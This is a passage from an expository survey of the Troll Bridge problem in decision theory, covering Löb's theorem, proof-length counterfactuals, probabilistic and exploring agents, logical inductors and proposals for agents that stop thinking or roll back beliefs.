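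Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs up to some length n, which answers the objection that the comparison is unfair when one of the two proofs doesn't exist. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 then grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10. The proof traces the agent's computation to show that it takes action 2, so the conditional "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is true because its first half is false. But any such proof is longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one.

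Real agents have limited resources, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version that does. Demski refers readers of *Troll Bridge* to it, but warns that a bounded search is not guaranteed to find the proof that causes the problem.

Eisenstat locates the fault in the step that corresponds to step 3 of the bridge derivation. There, one supposes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that its search must have succeeded. Since the search causes the action, this inference goes from effect to cause. It is still valid, because nothing else makes the agent take action 1, just as one could validly infer a lesion from smoking if only the lesion made people smoke. Pearl's method for physical causes blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. *A Counterexample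 to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* concludes that logic does not yet have a good analogue of this method.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revives the conjecture by proposing to add the facts one wants to keep as axioms, even if they contradict the action under consideration. For Eisenstat's case, one assumes both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. These assumptions are inconsistent, so every statement can be proved from them, but the proofs still differ in length. A payoff of 10 can be proved directly from the environment's code, while the proof of a payoff of 0 is longer because it has to go through Gödel's theorem. The method therefore favours 10, the correct payoff.

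The method gives poor answers where the assumptions lead quickly to a contradiction, because every statement and its negation then have fairly short proofs. For example, it cannot reproduce the mostly sensible reasoning mathematicians did about sets before Russell found a short contradiction in their axioms. Eisenstat then found a counterexample to the revived conjecture too. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities on logical statements as prices in a market. This requires generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

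Proof length is at least a partial counterfactual method, and it gives crossing the same −10 as the agent's own reasoning. The revised version gets Eisenstat's case right only because somebody chose to keep the consistency of PA as an axiom. The information about the bridge that the agent was missing comes from that choice, not from a rule about proof lengths.

### Does crossing control the consistency of arithmetic?

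Demski accepts the agent's decision to stay, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that PA is consistent. He objects that the agent is sure crossing would cause an explosion and reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. An agent that doesn't know whether its logic is consistent should arguably be unsure what would happen if it crossed.

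One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English. If I cross, the agent reasons, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means I have proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge will blow up. Demski accepted this as a fair paraphrase of the reasoning and found it neither obviously mad nor obviously sane.

L is hard to dispute as a statement about the agent. Crossing yields −10 only if PA is inconsistent, so L implies that the agent crosses only in that case. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves the conditional in line 1, and the agent crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. A bystander who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. Another reader accepted this but argued, and Demski agreed, that these counterfactuals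 are right for the bystander but wrong for the agent, because the agent's action depends on whether the logic is consistent, not the other way around.

The first reader doubted that the agent claims any such control. The reader's example was a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can (falsely) prove that jumping is wise. The reader asked whether this man, by choosing whether to jump, also chooses whether he is insane. Demski answered that the agent needs no opinion about control. It picks actions by what they imply, so it treats whatever an action implies as if the action brought it about. Defenders of CDT similarly accuse EDT of confusing correlation with causation, which EDT's supporters would also deny.

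The reader suggested an agent that accepts a proof about utility only if the proof runs from causes to effects. This would exclude step 3, but it might exclude too much. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. This argument also runs backwards from the action, but it seems reasonable. The reply was that the agent doesn't need this argument, because it can prove the bridge safe without mentioning its own action. PA proves that if the bridge is provably safe then it is safe, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that it is safe. A later example in the discussion was a bridge that is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. Knowing this equivalence isn't a sufficient reason to cross, because it also holds if the bridge is unsafe and the agent stays.

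Some supporters of proof-based decision theory instead accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. One commenter defended the agent by arguing that if you reason in PA, you can't rule out that PA is inconsistent. So you can't rule out seeing a ball stop and roll on at the same moment, which would make PA inconsistent. In that sense, the commenter argued, the ball controls the consistency of PA as much as the agent does.

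Demski replied that this conflates two statements. For every statement A, PA proves that A and not-A are not both true, so an agent that uses PA is certain that no ball does both. PA cannot prove a separate claim about the code numbers of proofs, that none of them encodes a proof of a contradiction. Demski had no direct objection to the idea that an agent could control the consistency of PA by doing what PA proves it won't do. But he found it absurd for the agent to be certain of an explosion when, in a sense, it believes this only because it believes it, and he pointed out that agents who think this way do badly. The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that an agent that acted only once it was sure of its own consistency would never act, which would not be a fault in its reasoning because it cannot have that certainty.

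When Eisenstat first found his counterexample, he considered a milder defence, that counterfactuals might depend on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA can't prove this. The defence didn't satisfy him, because a reasoner that only lacked information would be undecided about the outcome. PA instead gives a definite answer, as though some mechanism connected the action to PA's consistency.

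Demski illustrated the alleged error with a chess example. You see a move that puts your queen in danger but forces checkmate in four. You then reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you shouldn't make the move. This seems wrong, because you should work out what a move leads to before judging the sort of player who would make it. Otherwise you could avoid a move because it looks insane when it looks insane only because you avoid it.

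The first reader defended the player, arguing that someone who isn't certain of the checkmate is right to distrust queen sacrifices. The reader added that a player whose skill varies from day to day, and whose last few moves were poor, should be careful with moves that look very good to a bad player but that a bad player can't follow up. Demski conceded that if a move looks stupid on independent grounds, it makes sense to expect more stupid moves after it. He also conceded that if Troll Bridge is analogous to that case, the agent's reasoning makes sense.

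He still held a narrower claim, that the inference is mad if the move looks stupid only because you expect to play badly after making it, and you expect to play badly only because the move looks stupid. He had no natural example of a player who reasons like this, and he did not offer the chess case as an argument for CDT. He had defended EDT against similar criticisms elsewhere, and he thought those defences work for the chess case but not for Troll Bridge.

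*Pitfalls with Proofs*, a retelling from 2022, makes the stronger claim that the agent's proof is circular because it works only for someone who already accepts it. Several of its readers objected instead that the agent would have to assume its own consistency, or prove "if X is provable, then X" for every X, and that either would make its logic inconsistent. The derivation above needs neither, since it proves that conditional only for L and derives the inconsistency of PA under its assumptions. It isn't logically circular either, because Löb's theorem justifies the last step. If there is any circularity, it is in using the result to choose, since the agent's readiness to act on proofs about crossing is part of what makes L provable.

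Demski granted that the reasoning may be sane after all for an agent that acts on proofs. This agent can't prove that crossing is safe, and it never takes a risk without a proof, so it has an independent reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. An agent that weighs probabilities lacks this reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk.

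## Troll Bridge for an agent that weighs probabilities

*Troll Bridge* presents the probabilistic version as the more serious problem. Demski could fault only the proof-based agent's reasoning, not its decision to stay off the bridge. An agent that weighs probabilities can take risks, as people do when they drive to work without proof that they will arrive, so staying off the bridge seems to be the wrong action for it.

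Let p be the probability that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses. With the usual payoffs,

- crossing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p
- staying is worth 0

so crossing is right whenever p is below one half. An agent that puts the risk at 1% should expect 9.8 from crossing. If the explosion costs only 0.000001, crossing is right unless p is above about 0.9999999. In general, with a possible gain g and a possible loss d, the break-even probability is g / (g + d).

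According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, refusing to cross would look "totally reasonable rather than insane" if the refusal depended on a high enough probability of inconsistency. But the agent refuses whatever it believed at the start. Demski makes a similar point about the payoffs in the discussion of *Troll Bridge*. Some choice of payoffs that keeps the three outcomes in the same order should make the risk worth taking, but the agent refuses under all of them.

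### The derivation with probabilities

The agent's probabilities respect logic, which means that they give probability zero to everything PA refutes and therefore probability one to everything it proves. For now, suppose that the agent is logically omniscient, so that its probabilities already reflect every proof in PA. The two programs are:

```
A():                                     (the agent)
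  1. if P(cross) = 0:                    cross
  2. if P(stay) = 0:                     stay
  3. if E(U | cross) > E(U | stay):      cross
  4. otherwise:                          stay

U():                                     (the environment)
  if A() crosses by line 1:              return -10
  if A() crosses by line 3:              return +10
  otherwise:                             return 0
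```

Lines 1 and 2 are the chicken rule for probabilities. They also ensure that both conditional expectations are defined when the agent compares them. The troll punishes the agent only for a misfire, which is when the agent crosses by line 1 because it was certain that it wouldn't cross.

Suppose the agent gives probability zero only to what PA refutes. Then it misfires exactly when PA is inconsistent. A misfire requires PA to refute crossing. But PA could then prove that it had refuted crossing and, from line 1, that the agent crosses, so PA would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA refutes everything, including crossing, so the agent misfires. Since a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, the agent has to give a misfire some positive probability, but this can be as small as we like.

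As before, let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". PA can carry out the following steps.

1. Suppose that L is provable: □L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, it crosses by line 1 or line 3.
3. Consider line 3. The agent reaches it only if both actions have positive probability.
4. By step 1, PA refutes "the agent crosses and U is not −10", so this statement has probability zero. Therefore P(U = −10 | cross) = 1, and E(U | cross) = −10.
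5. PA proves from the environment's code that staying yields 0, so E(U | stay) = 0. Line 3 would need −10 to be greater than 0, so the agent didn't cross by line 3.
6. The agent therefore crossed by line 1, the troll acts, and U = −10.
7. Dropping both assumptions leaves □L → L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

Because the agent's probabilities respect logic, its conditional expectation for crossing is −10. If PA is consistent, line 1 doesn't apply, and the agent stays and gets 0. It would have got 10 if its code had sent it across by line 3.

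The payoffs enter the argument only at step 5, which requires an explosion to be worse than staying. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so the agent refuses to cross even when an explosion is worse by only 0.000001. A merely cautious agent would accept a small enough loss, so excessive caution, which one reader had blamed, does not explain the refusal.

The rule for ties makes no difference either. Demski has the agent stay when the options tie because this leaves fewer cases to check. For an agent that crosses when they tie, he changes the troll so that it punishes those crossings too. This change is unnecessary, because the expectations in steps 4 and 5 are −10 and 0, which aren't tied.

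We can now see what happened to the small probability of a misfire. Every misfire is a crossing, so

P(misfire | cross) = P(misfire) / P(cross).

Suppose an agent gives 1% to a misfire and, before taking L into account, 50% to crossing. The risk of a misfire if it crosses is then 1%/50%, or 2%, and crossing is worth 9.6. But under L, the agent crosses only if it misfires, so the two events must have the same probability and the risk must be 100%. The agent can keep its 1% for a misfire if it lowers its probability of crossing to 1%. It then doubts its logic no more than before, but it is certain that crossing would be a misfire.

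The break-even calculation supposed that the agent crosses and left the probability of a misfire at 1%, which gave a counterfactual expectation of 9.8. The agent's conditional expectation is −10. The two expectations differ in the same way in the smoking lesion problem, but the correlation between the act and the bad outcome is part of that problem's setup, while in Troll Bridge the agent's own way of choosing creates it.

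### Does uncertainty protect the agent?

Demski added the probabilistic version to his post after several readers suggested that uncertainty would solve the problem. One of them, Andrew Sauer, argued that an agent that was confident but not certain of its consistency would cross because crossing has positive expected utility. That is a legitimate reason to cross, and it doesn't show that the agent is inconsistent. Sauer added that surviving would give the agent outside evidence that its logic is consistent.

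In the proof-based argument, if the agent crosses, PA must have proved something good about crossing. Sauer objected that an uncertain agent could cross without such a proof, using a rule of thumb that gives it a 99% chance of reaching the other side.

This is a sound objection to that step, but the derivation above doesn't rely on the step. The derivation allows that the agent might cross because it expects a good outcome, then rules this out because that expectation would have to agree with the proof of L. Demski replied that a proof is still a proof for an uncertain agent. Someone can be 99% sure that a large number is prime, but if they then find a factor, the probability drops to zero. Similarly, an agent that is 99% sure it can cross safely can't keep that estimate once it has a proof of L.

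The comparison with the prime number is imperfect, though. The number has its factor whatever anyone thinks, while L is provable only because the agent would be certain of L if L were provable. Demski calls the agent's reasoning "absolutely circular" for this reason, and adds that even an agent that thought crossing was probably a bad idea shouldn't be certain that it was.

Weighing probabilities doesn't solve Troll Bridge, although it does help with a related problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. In earlier work on this question, agents had to prove that their actions met some criterion, and Löb's theorem stood in the way. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents who reason with probabilities don't face that obstacle. An agent that can't get a proof can often settle for a high probability.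 On the bridge, however, the agent does get a proof, and it proves that the troll will blow up the bridge if it crosses.

### An agent that might miss the proof

Sauer later raised another objection, to the assumption of logical omniscience. No real agent knows every consequence of PA. If □ means "provable in PA", step 4 fails for a limited agent, because L might be provable without the agent having seen the proof, and the agent could then still expect crossing to go well. If □ instead means "the agent's search can find a proof", step 4 holds, but a limited search finds only finitely many proofs. A system that proves only finitely many things can't contain PA, so Löb's theorem seems not to apply. Sauer found it strange that an omniscient agent should be easier to trick than a limited one.

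Demski agreed that □ has to have the second meaning, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem by Critch covers. The search is limited, but the theory that reasons about the search needn't be. Let S be that theory, and let p(k) be a statement about some number k, such as the length of proof that an agent can search. The theorem is then:

**If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then there is a threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k.**

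The theorem has conditions on both S and f:

- S must be able to represent every computable function. It must also write a number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does, and allow proofs to introduce abbreviations. PA with these two conveniences qualifies.
- The limit f(k) must be computable and must eventually outgrow E(c × log k) for every constant c. Here E is a function that bounds how much longer a proof gets when S has to prove that the proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

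The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also keeps track of lengths. In place of the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then X", it uses a statement about k that amounts to "if this statement has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The limit g(k) grows faster than log k but more slowly than f(k). A single proof of fixed length establishes this statement for all large k. Adapting it to a particular k means writing in the number k, which adds about log k characters. Since g(k) grows faster than log k, the adapted proof fits within the limit for large enough k. The statement then has a short enough proof to satisfy its own condition, and p(k) follows.

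Intuition is unreliable for predicting what a limited proof search will find about itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about the two programs that cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. At first, none gave a correct answer with a valid argument, and most expected each program to wait for the other until both searches reached their limits.

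We can apply the theorem to the bridge using an agent that checks every proof of up to k characters before it acts, and whose probabilities are consistent with all the proofs it finds. Let p(k) be the statement "if this agent crosses, then U = −10".

1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it.
2. For large enough k, it also finds the short proof that staying yields 0.
3. As in the original derivation, it can then cross only by line 1, so p(k) is true.
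4. S can carry out this argument for every large k. That is the premise of the theorem with f(k) = k, so S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
5. The proof for a particular k is only about log k characters long, plus a constant. An agent with a large enough k therefore finds it and stays.

The last step matters because the existence of a proof wouldn't affect an agent that couldn't reach it.

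The reply to Sauer has limits. The theorem guarantees a threshold but doesn't give its size, and an agent below the threshold may well cross. The theorem also requires the agent to check every possible proof up to some length that grows fast enough with k. The square root of k characters is enough, but the theorem doesn't cover a search that skips some proofs of every length. Practical theorem provers skip most possible texts, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Demski likewise says that the argument needs some further assumptions.

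Sauer is right that some limited agents escape. They escape only because they haven't found the proof, and such an agent could lose its 10 by searching more thoroughly. The agent in the five-and-ten problem likewise took the worse bill once its search was long enough.

*Troll Bridge* also acknowledges that a Bayesian agent that updates on proofs is a poor model of uncertainty about logic and logical inductors are a better one. Demski states a similar result for logical inductors but omits the proof. The forum post *passing troll bridge* calls the argument "rather sketchy" and reports that further discussion suggested such an agent might cross. That case involves many crossings in a row, so experience matters as well as proof.

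### How closely expectations must follow proofs

The troll punishes the chicken rule, but removing the rule would make the agent refuse every bridge, including those without trolls. If line 1 instead made the agent stay when P(cross) = 0, PA would prove by Löb's theorem that the agent doesn't cross.

The key premise is that the agent's expectations respect logic, which the derivation uses at step 4. Without it, the agent could cross by line 3 even though PA had proved L. The troll would not interfere, the agent would get 10, and L would be false. PA could then no longer prove that if L is provable, L is true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

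Suppose the agent respects logic a little less strictly, so that a proof of L raises its conditional probability of an explosion to c instead of to 1, and that it still expects 0 from staying. Its expected value for crossing is then 10 − 20c. With c = 0.99 this is −9.8, which is worse than staying, so step 5 still excludes a crossing by line 3, the rest of the derivation goes through, and the agent stays. With these payoffs, the agent escapes this argument only if c is below one half, the same break-even value as before, and by then it has more or less stopped reasoning by proof.

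A little doubt does help when the explosion is nearly harmless. If the explosion has a utility of −0.000001, an agent with c = 0.99 still expects about 0.1 from crossing, so it crosses and gets 10. How much an agent has to distrust proofs in order to cross therefore depends on the payoffs.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts that looseness of this kind can block the argument but finds it "worryingly unprincipled". An agent has a good reason to respect logic strictly: if it gives 1% to a statement PA refutes, it would pay up to a cent for a ticket that wins a dollar if the statement is true, and lose that money. Removing the looseness prevents this loss, but at some point it also makes the agent refuse to cross. No principle about forming accurate beliefs gives the agent a reason to stop before that point.

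The argument doesn't apply to an agent that starts with no logic and learns only to predict what it observes, because such an agent has no proofs to respect. But it would become vulnerable if it came to believe strongly in a theory like PA.

The derivation requires only that the two expectations compared in line 3 follow proofs, since step 5 uses no others. If line 3 instead compared counterfactual expectations that didn't have to agree with proofs, the agent could respect logic in all its beliefs and still cross.

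## Crossing repeatedly: exploration, experience and limits on reasoning

An agent that meets the bridge every day might not need a theory of what would happen if it crossed, because it could cross occasionally and find out. Under *random exploration*, the agent sometimes tries each action regardless of what it expects, so it gets feedback even on actions it would otherwise avoid. If the agent could learn what to expect this way, nobody would have to work out which counterfactuals are correct.

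Exploration turns out to be a close relative of the chicken rule. *Troll Bridge* connects the two through four rules:

1. If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
2. If you give an action probability zero, take it.
3. If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
4. Take each action at random with probability ε.

Rules 1 and 2 are equivalent for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly what its logic refutes. Rule 3 extends the same treatment to unlikely actions. The conditional expectation for an action with a one-in-a-million probability is defined, but it is based on almost no experience. Under rule 3, an agent that becomes too confident that it will take one action takes a different one. Rule 4 replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness.

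The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any reason other than crossing being a good idea, such as a coin toss. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses without believing that the expected value of crossing is positive, a condition that covers both the chicken rule and exploration.

### What exploring teaches the agent

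Suppose the agent explores on 2% of days by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. On the other days it chooses whichever action has had better results so far. A safe crossing is again worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10.

- If the agent normally crosses, it crosses on about 99 days in 100. One of those crossings is exploratory and ends in an explosion, so crossing pays 9.8 on average.
- If it normally stays, it crosses on about one day in 100, always because of the coin. Crossing pays −10 on average.

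Both averages are accurate, and each gives the agent a reason to continue the habit that produced it. Exploration usually works like a randomised experiment. Because the agent chooses at random, the result reflects the action and not the agent's reasons for taking it. Here the result depends on whether the choice was random, so exploration shows the agent what happens when it crosses at random, but the agent needs to know what happens when it crosses deliberately.

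A typical reinforcement learner is in this position. It does no logical reasoning, but keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, adjusts the estimates as rewards come in, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If its initial estimate for crossing the bridge is high, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If the initial estimate is low, it crosses only when it explores, and each explosion keeps the estimate low.

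Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners of this kind in environments that respond to the agent's policy. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. On the bridge, both habits meet this condition, so the learner could settle on either, depending on its starting point.

Demski thinks the reinforcement learner's failure to cross is not a real case of Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he proposes two tests for a real case. The first is whether crossing is impossible for the agent whatever it believes at the start. The learner fails to cross only if it starts out pessimistic. That is unfortunate, but it shows only that exploration can mislead an agent when the environment can detect that the agent is exploring.

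A stricter troll could also punish any crossing that isn't supported by a record of successful crossings. Then no learner would ever cross safely, because even the first success would require a record of earlier ones. This version passes the first test but fails the second, because the agent no longer seems to have a way out that it refuses to take. Demski remarks that an agent that gets burned every time it puts its hand in a fire is right to stop, and there is nothing wrong with its reasoning.

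### An exploring agent that respects logic

The optimistic learner's way out fails once the agent reasons with logic. Each day, this agent explores with a small probability, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross or stay. Otherwise it follows the one-shot agent's program, including the chicken rule, but breaks ties at random.

The troll punishes crossings that come from exploring or from the chicken rule. (In Demski's version, it punishes crossing if the agent explores or PA is inconsistent, which is slightly harder to handle.) For a given day, let L be the statement "if the agent crosses today, then U = −10".

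The one-shot derivation carries over with one more case. If L is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it can cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule. The troll punishes crossing for either reason, so L is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, L is provable.

The agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes each time. The argument doesn't use the agent's record of safe crossings, so even a perfect record wouldn't change the conclusion.

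But this agent is logically omniscient, so it has L before the first day and has no chance to build up a record. To see whether experience could compete with the proof, we need an agent that learns some things before it can prove them.

### Logical inductors

The dominant theories of rational choice do not describe such an agent, because they assume one that can perform every relevant computation (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then this is a logical truth and follows from any statement, including 1+1=2. The laws of probability then require a reasoner to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2, even if nobody has computed the digit.

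Their alternative, the logical inductor, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A collection of programs trades the shares while a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. The prices must not allow any efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

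Suppose the price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large n. A trader could get rich by selling these shares, since only about one in ten would pay out. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents long before the theorem prover reaches those digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues stress that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm. Logical inductor decision theory uses one to build an agent that faces a long sequence of similar problems. The agent uses the inductor's prices to calculate the expected utility conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest value, though it sometimes explores. On the bridge, traders who bet on safe crossings can make money well before the theorem prover proves anything about the troll.

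Demski asserts in *Troll Bridge* that the agent may cross for a long time, reliably getting 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. "Then, one day, it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing the bridge!" He omits the proof of this claim because it is more complicated than the earlier ones.

He had sketched one for a closely related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), but warned that he hadn't checked it in detail. There, a safe crossing is worth 10, staying is worth 5 and an explosion is worth 0. Let L(n) be the statement "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0".

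1. Suppose the theorem prover has produced a proof of L(n) by the time the agent consults the market on day n.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on day n. Either it was exploring or the market favoured crossing.
3. If n is large enough, the prices roughly agree with the proof. The market then expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so it didn't favour crossing.
4. The agent was therefore exploring, and it gets 0.
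5. So for large n, if L(n) has a proof, L(n) is true. By Löb's theorem, L(n) has a proof for every large n, and from some day on the agent stays unless it explores.

Paul Christiano doubted this in a comment and warned that one has to be very careful with "large enough" and with Löb's theorem. He suggested considering what happens if a trader starts with 90% of the market's money and tries hard to get the agent to cross.

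Demski replied that the answer depends on how the market treats proofs. In one version of logical induction, a statement's price jumps to $1 as soon as the theorem prover proves it, so a proof that crossing is bad would eliminate the wealthy trader immediately. In another, the price approaches $1 quickly after a proof instead of jumping there. Demski expected the same outcome in that version, but could see how the difference might block the argument.

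### A limit on bets

Diffractor, a forum author, took up this question in *passing troll bridge* (2018). A safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0, and the troll acts only when the agent explores. Diffractor thinks the agent probably ends up refusing to cross if the price of a sentence jumps to $1 when it is proved. The standard market from *Logical Induction* seems to allow the same failure, because of a loophole in how it limits traders.

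The standard market gives traders budgets and scales down any trade that could make a trader lose more than its budget. It calculates possible losses over every outcome that the theorem prover hasn't yet excluded. Once a statement has a proof, none of these outcomes makes it false, so buying shares in it can't lose money and the budget no longer limits the purchase. A trader can wait for the proof, compute the largest number it can, and buy that many shares. This purchase outweighs all bets against the statement, so the agent comes to believe what has been proved, as the Löbian argument requires.

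Diffractor's market also limits the number of shares. A trader with a budget of $1 and no profits so far can trade at most one share at a time, even if the statement has a proof. If a proof that crossing leads to an explosion turned up, rich traders who bet on safe crossings could outbid those who bet on the proof. The agent would then disbelieve the proof and cross safely. So "if L has a proof, then L is true" no longer follows, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the proof of L doesn't turn up.

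The limit only helps if the market contains a rich trader who bets on safe crossings, so Diffractor adds one, the *enforcer*, with a starting budget X. From a chosen day on, the enforcer buys shares that pay $1 if the agent crosses safely, with the bet cancelled if the agent stays. It starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents and commits its whole budget by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. By the chosen day, the market's expectation for staying has settled to within 0.005 of 0.5. So as long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying and the agent crosses.

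The other traders can stop the agent only by selling enough of these shares to bring the price down. The bridge explodes only when the agent explores, so a share they sell for at most 51 cents nearly always pays out $1. With the 2% exploration rate used above, they lose at least 47 cents a share on average. At the start, they can trade no more than about seven shares in total. They could force the price down only if they became richer than the enforcer, and Diffractor argues that a large enough X can make this arbitrarily unlikely.

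Diffractor did not prove this last step. It resembles the gambler's ruin results, in which a gambler who keeps playing an unfavourable game eventually goes broke. Diffractor needs a version in which such a gambler faces a much richer opponent and almost certainly never catches up. Diffractor is "extremely confident" that this version exists.

The argument also assumes that the theorem prover doesn't report explosions sooner than safe crossings. If it reported every explosion promptly but most safe crossings late, the enforcer would take its losses at once while its money stayed tied up in bets it was going to win.

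The enforcer succeeds only because it entered the market first. Suppose Diffractor had instead added a rich trader that bets on explosions and keeps the price of a safe crossing below 49 cents. The agent would then cross only when exploring, and the bridge would explode each time. This trader would win every bet that wasn't cancelled and get richer. With the limit on shares, the agent is therefore in roughly the same position as the reinforcement learner, and its initial traders (a kind of prior) determine whether it crosses. The agent still passes Demski's first test, because refusing is no longer inevitable.

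Because of this limit, Diffractor's market isn't strictly a logical inductor. When the theorem prover settles a statement, the market price approaches the right value so slowly that a trader whose bets grew very fast could make unlimited profits from the gap, but the market forbids such bets. Diffractor says that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for this market, with changes to a few of the proofs, because the traders in those proofs never needed to bet more than they could afford.

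The limit is an example of the looseness that *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls unprincipled, since removing the limit would improve the agent's beliefs. Demski parodies the advice to keep it as "hang loose in this one case, would you?" He would like to see someone pursue the idea further, especially if they could find a principled reason to be loose on the bridge and strict elsewhere. The inductor keeps most of its good properties after the change, so little is lost by being loose, but that doesn't justify treating the bridge differently from other cases.

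Diffractor didn't regard the construction as a real solution either, calling it "custom-designed and horribly hacky", and expected a proper solution not to need exploration steps. Demski later argued for dropping them because an agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one. He prefers agents that experiment when they expect the information to be worth the short-term loss. Such an agent can avoid pressing the button only if it already has some expectation about what the button does.

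### Stopping early and rolling back

If the proof causes the problem, perhaps the agent should avoid finding it. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a reader called Chantiel described how it might do this. The agent reasons that crossing is probably safe, because the troll punishes only bad reasons for crossing and the agent's own reasons are usually good. It then crosses without reasoning any further.

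Demski asked what would make the agent stop thinking. Thinking more is usually a good idea, so the agent needs a reason to stop, and if that reason is the Troll Bridge proof, the agent has already found the proof.

Chantiel then made the proposal more precise by giving the agent an additional action, "stop thinking about this". The agent would regularly use evidential decision theory to decide whether to take it. It might notice that a line of thought was dangerous before reaching the harmful conclusion. It could also choose a method of inference that tends to reveal such dangers early.

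Demski replied that ordinary evidential decision theory can't do this, because an agent has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act on them. One would have to start from something that already describes thinking for longer, such as a logical inductor. Even then, an agent that wrongly judged a line of thought harmful couldn't correct the mistake, because it would never follow that line of thought to the end.

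Timing is also a problem. The agent has to stop thinking very early, because the proof is short and the agent may find it before it first considers stopping. But an inductor's prices take a while to become sensible, so the agent would have to make the delicate decision of what not to think about when its beliefs are least reliable.

The agent in Demski's 2017 sketch already uses a compromise of this kind. On day n, it runs its market for only a short time, say log n steps, and uses those early prices to choose a policy for handling what it learns later. This works in several problems where knowing more makes an agent do worse. In one of them, the agent loses because it can calculate what someone else has predicted about it. Chantiel thought that an agent able to handle that problem by controlling its thoughts would pass Troll Bridge "for free".

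According to Demski's sketch, it wouldn't, because the short run has to get longer as n grows, or the early prices would never improve. It eventually becomes long enough to include the proof. In a later comment on the same post, Martín Soto argued that no general rule can find the right stopping point, since an agent can learn too little or too much before it stops. A designer could choose the right point only by already knowing which information the agent should use, or by being lucky with the prior.

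Chantiel's second proposal lets the agent find the proof, then return to its earlier beliefs, mark that path of reasoning as forbidden and explore a different one. The agent can't do this whenever it gets bad news, or it would delude itself. Chantiel suggested letting the agent choose its own rule for when to roll back. An agent using evidential decision theory would reject the rule "undo every thought that lowers my expected utility", because an agent with that rule would do badly, but it might accept "undo any Troll Bridge proof".

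Demski answered that an agent that returned to exactly its earlier state would have the same thoughts again. So something has to be different, such as the mark on the forbidden path, and the agent may be able to work out from that difference what it was supposed to forget. To be safe, the decision to roll back would have to use only information the agent had before the harmful thought. But then the agent is just deciding when to stop, as in the first proposal.

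Forgetting can also leave the agent worse off than before. In Demski's example, Omega, a powerful predictor, rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent ever realises that this is the rule. An agent that never realises it is left alone. An agent that realises it and then rolls back its beliefs is still subject to the rule but no longer remembers which action is safe, so it acts as it would have without that knowledge and Omega punishes it. Demski describes rolled-back beliefs as "contaminated" by the reasoning before the rollback.

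Chantiel made a further point that these replies do not answer. If an agent tries to avoid proofs that crossing is bad, then its crossing no longer shows that the chicken rule made it cross. It may have crossed because it avoided the proof, which the agent itself would consider reasonable. The usual derivation then fails, although Chantiel allowed that a more complicated one might replace it. Demski replied that such an agent, like every other agent that gets across, has given up having its expectations about crossing follow from everything its logic can prove.

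## Two methods written out in full: logical graphs and reflective oracles

If an agent no longer bases its expectations about crossing on its proofs, it needs another basis for them, which a counterfactual method is supposed to provide. Two proposals describe such a method precisely enough to work through examples by hand. One represents the agent's algorithm as a node in a graph. The other lets the agent choose its own counterfactuals with the help of an imaginary device called a reflective oracle.

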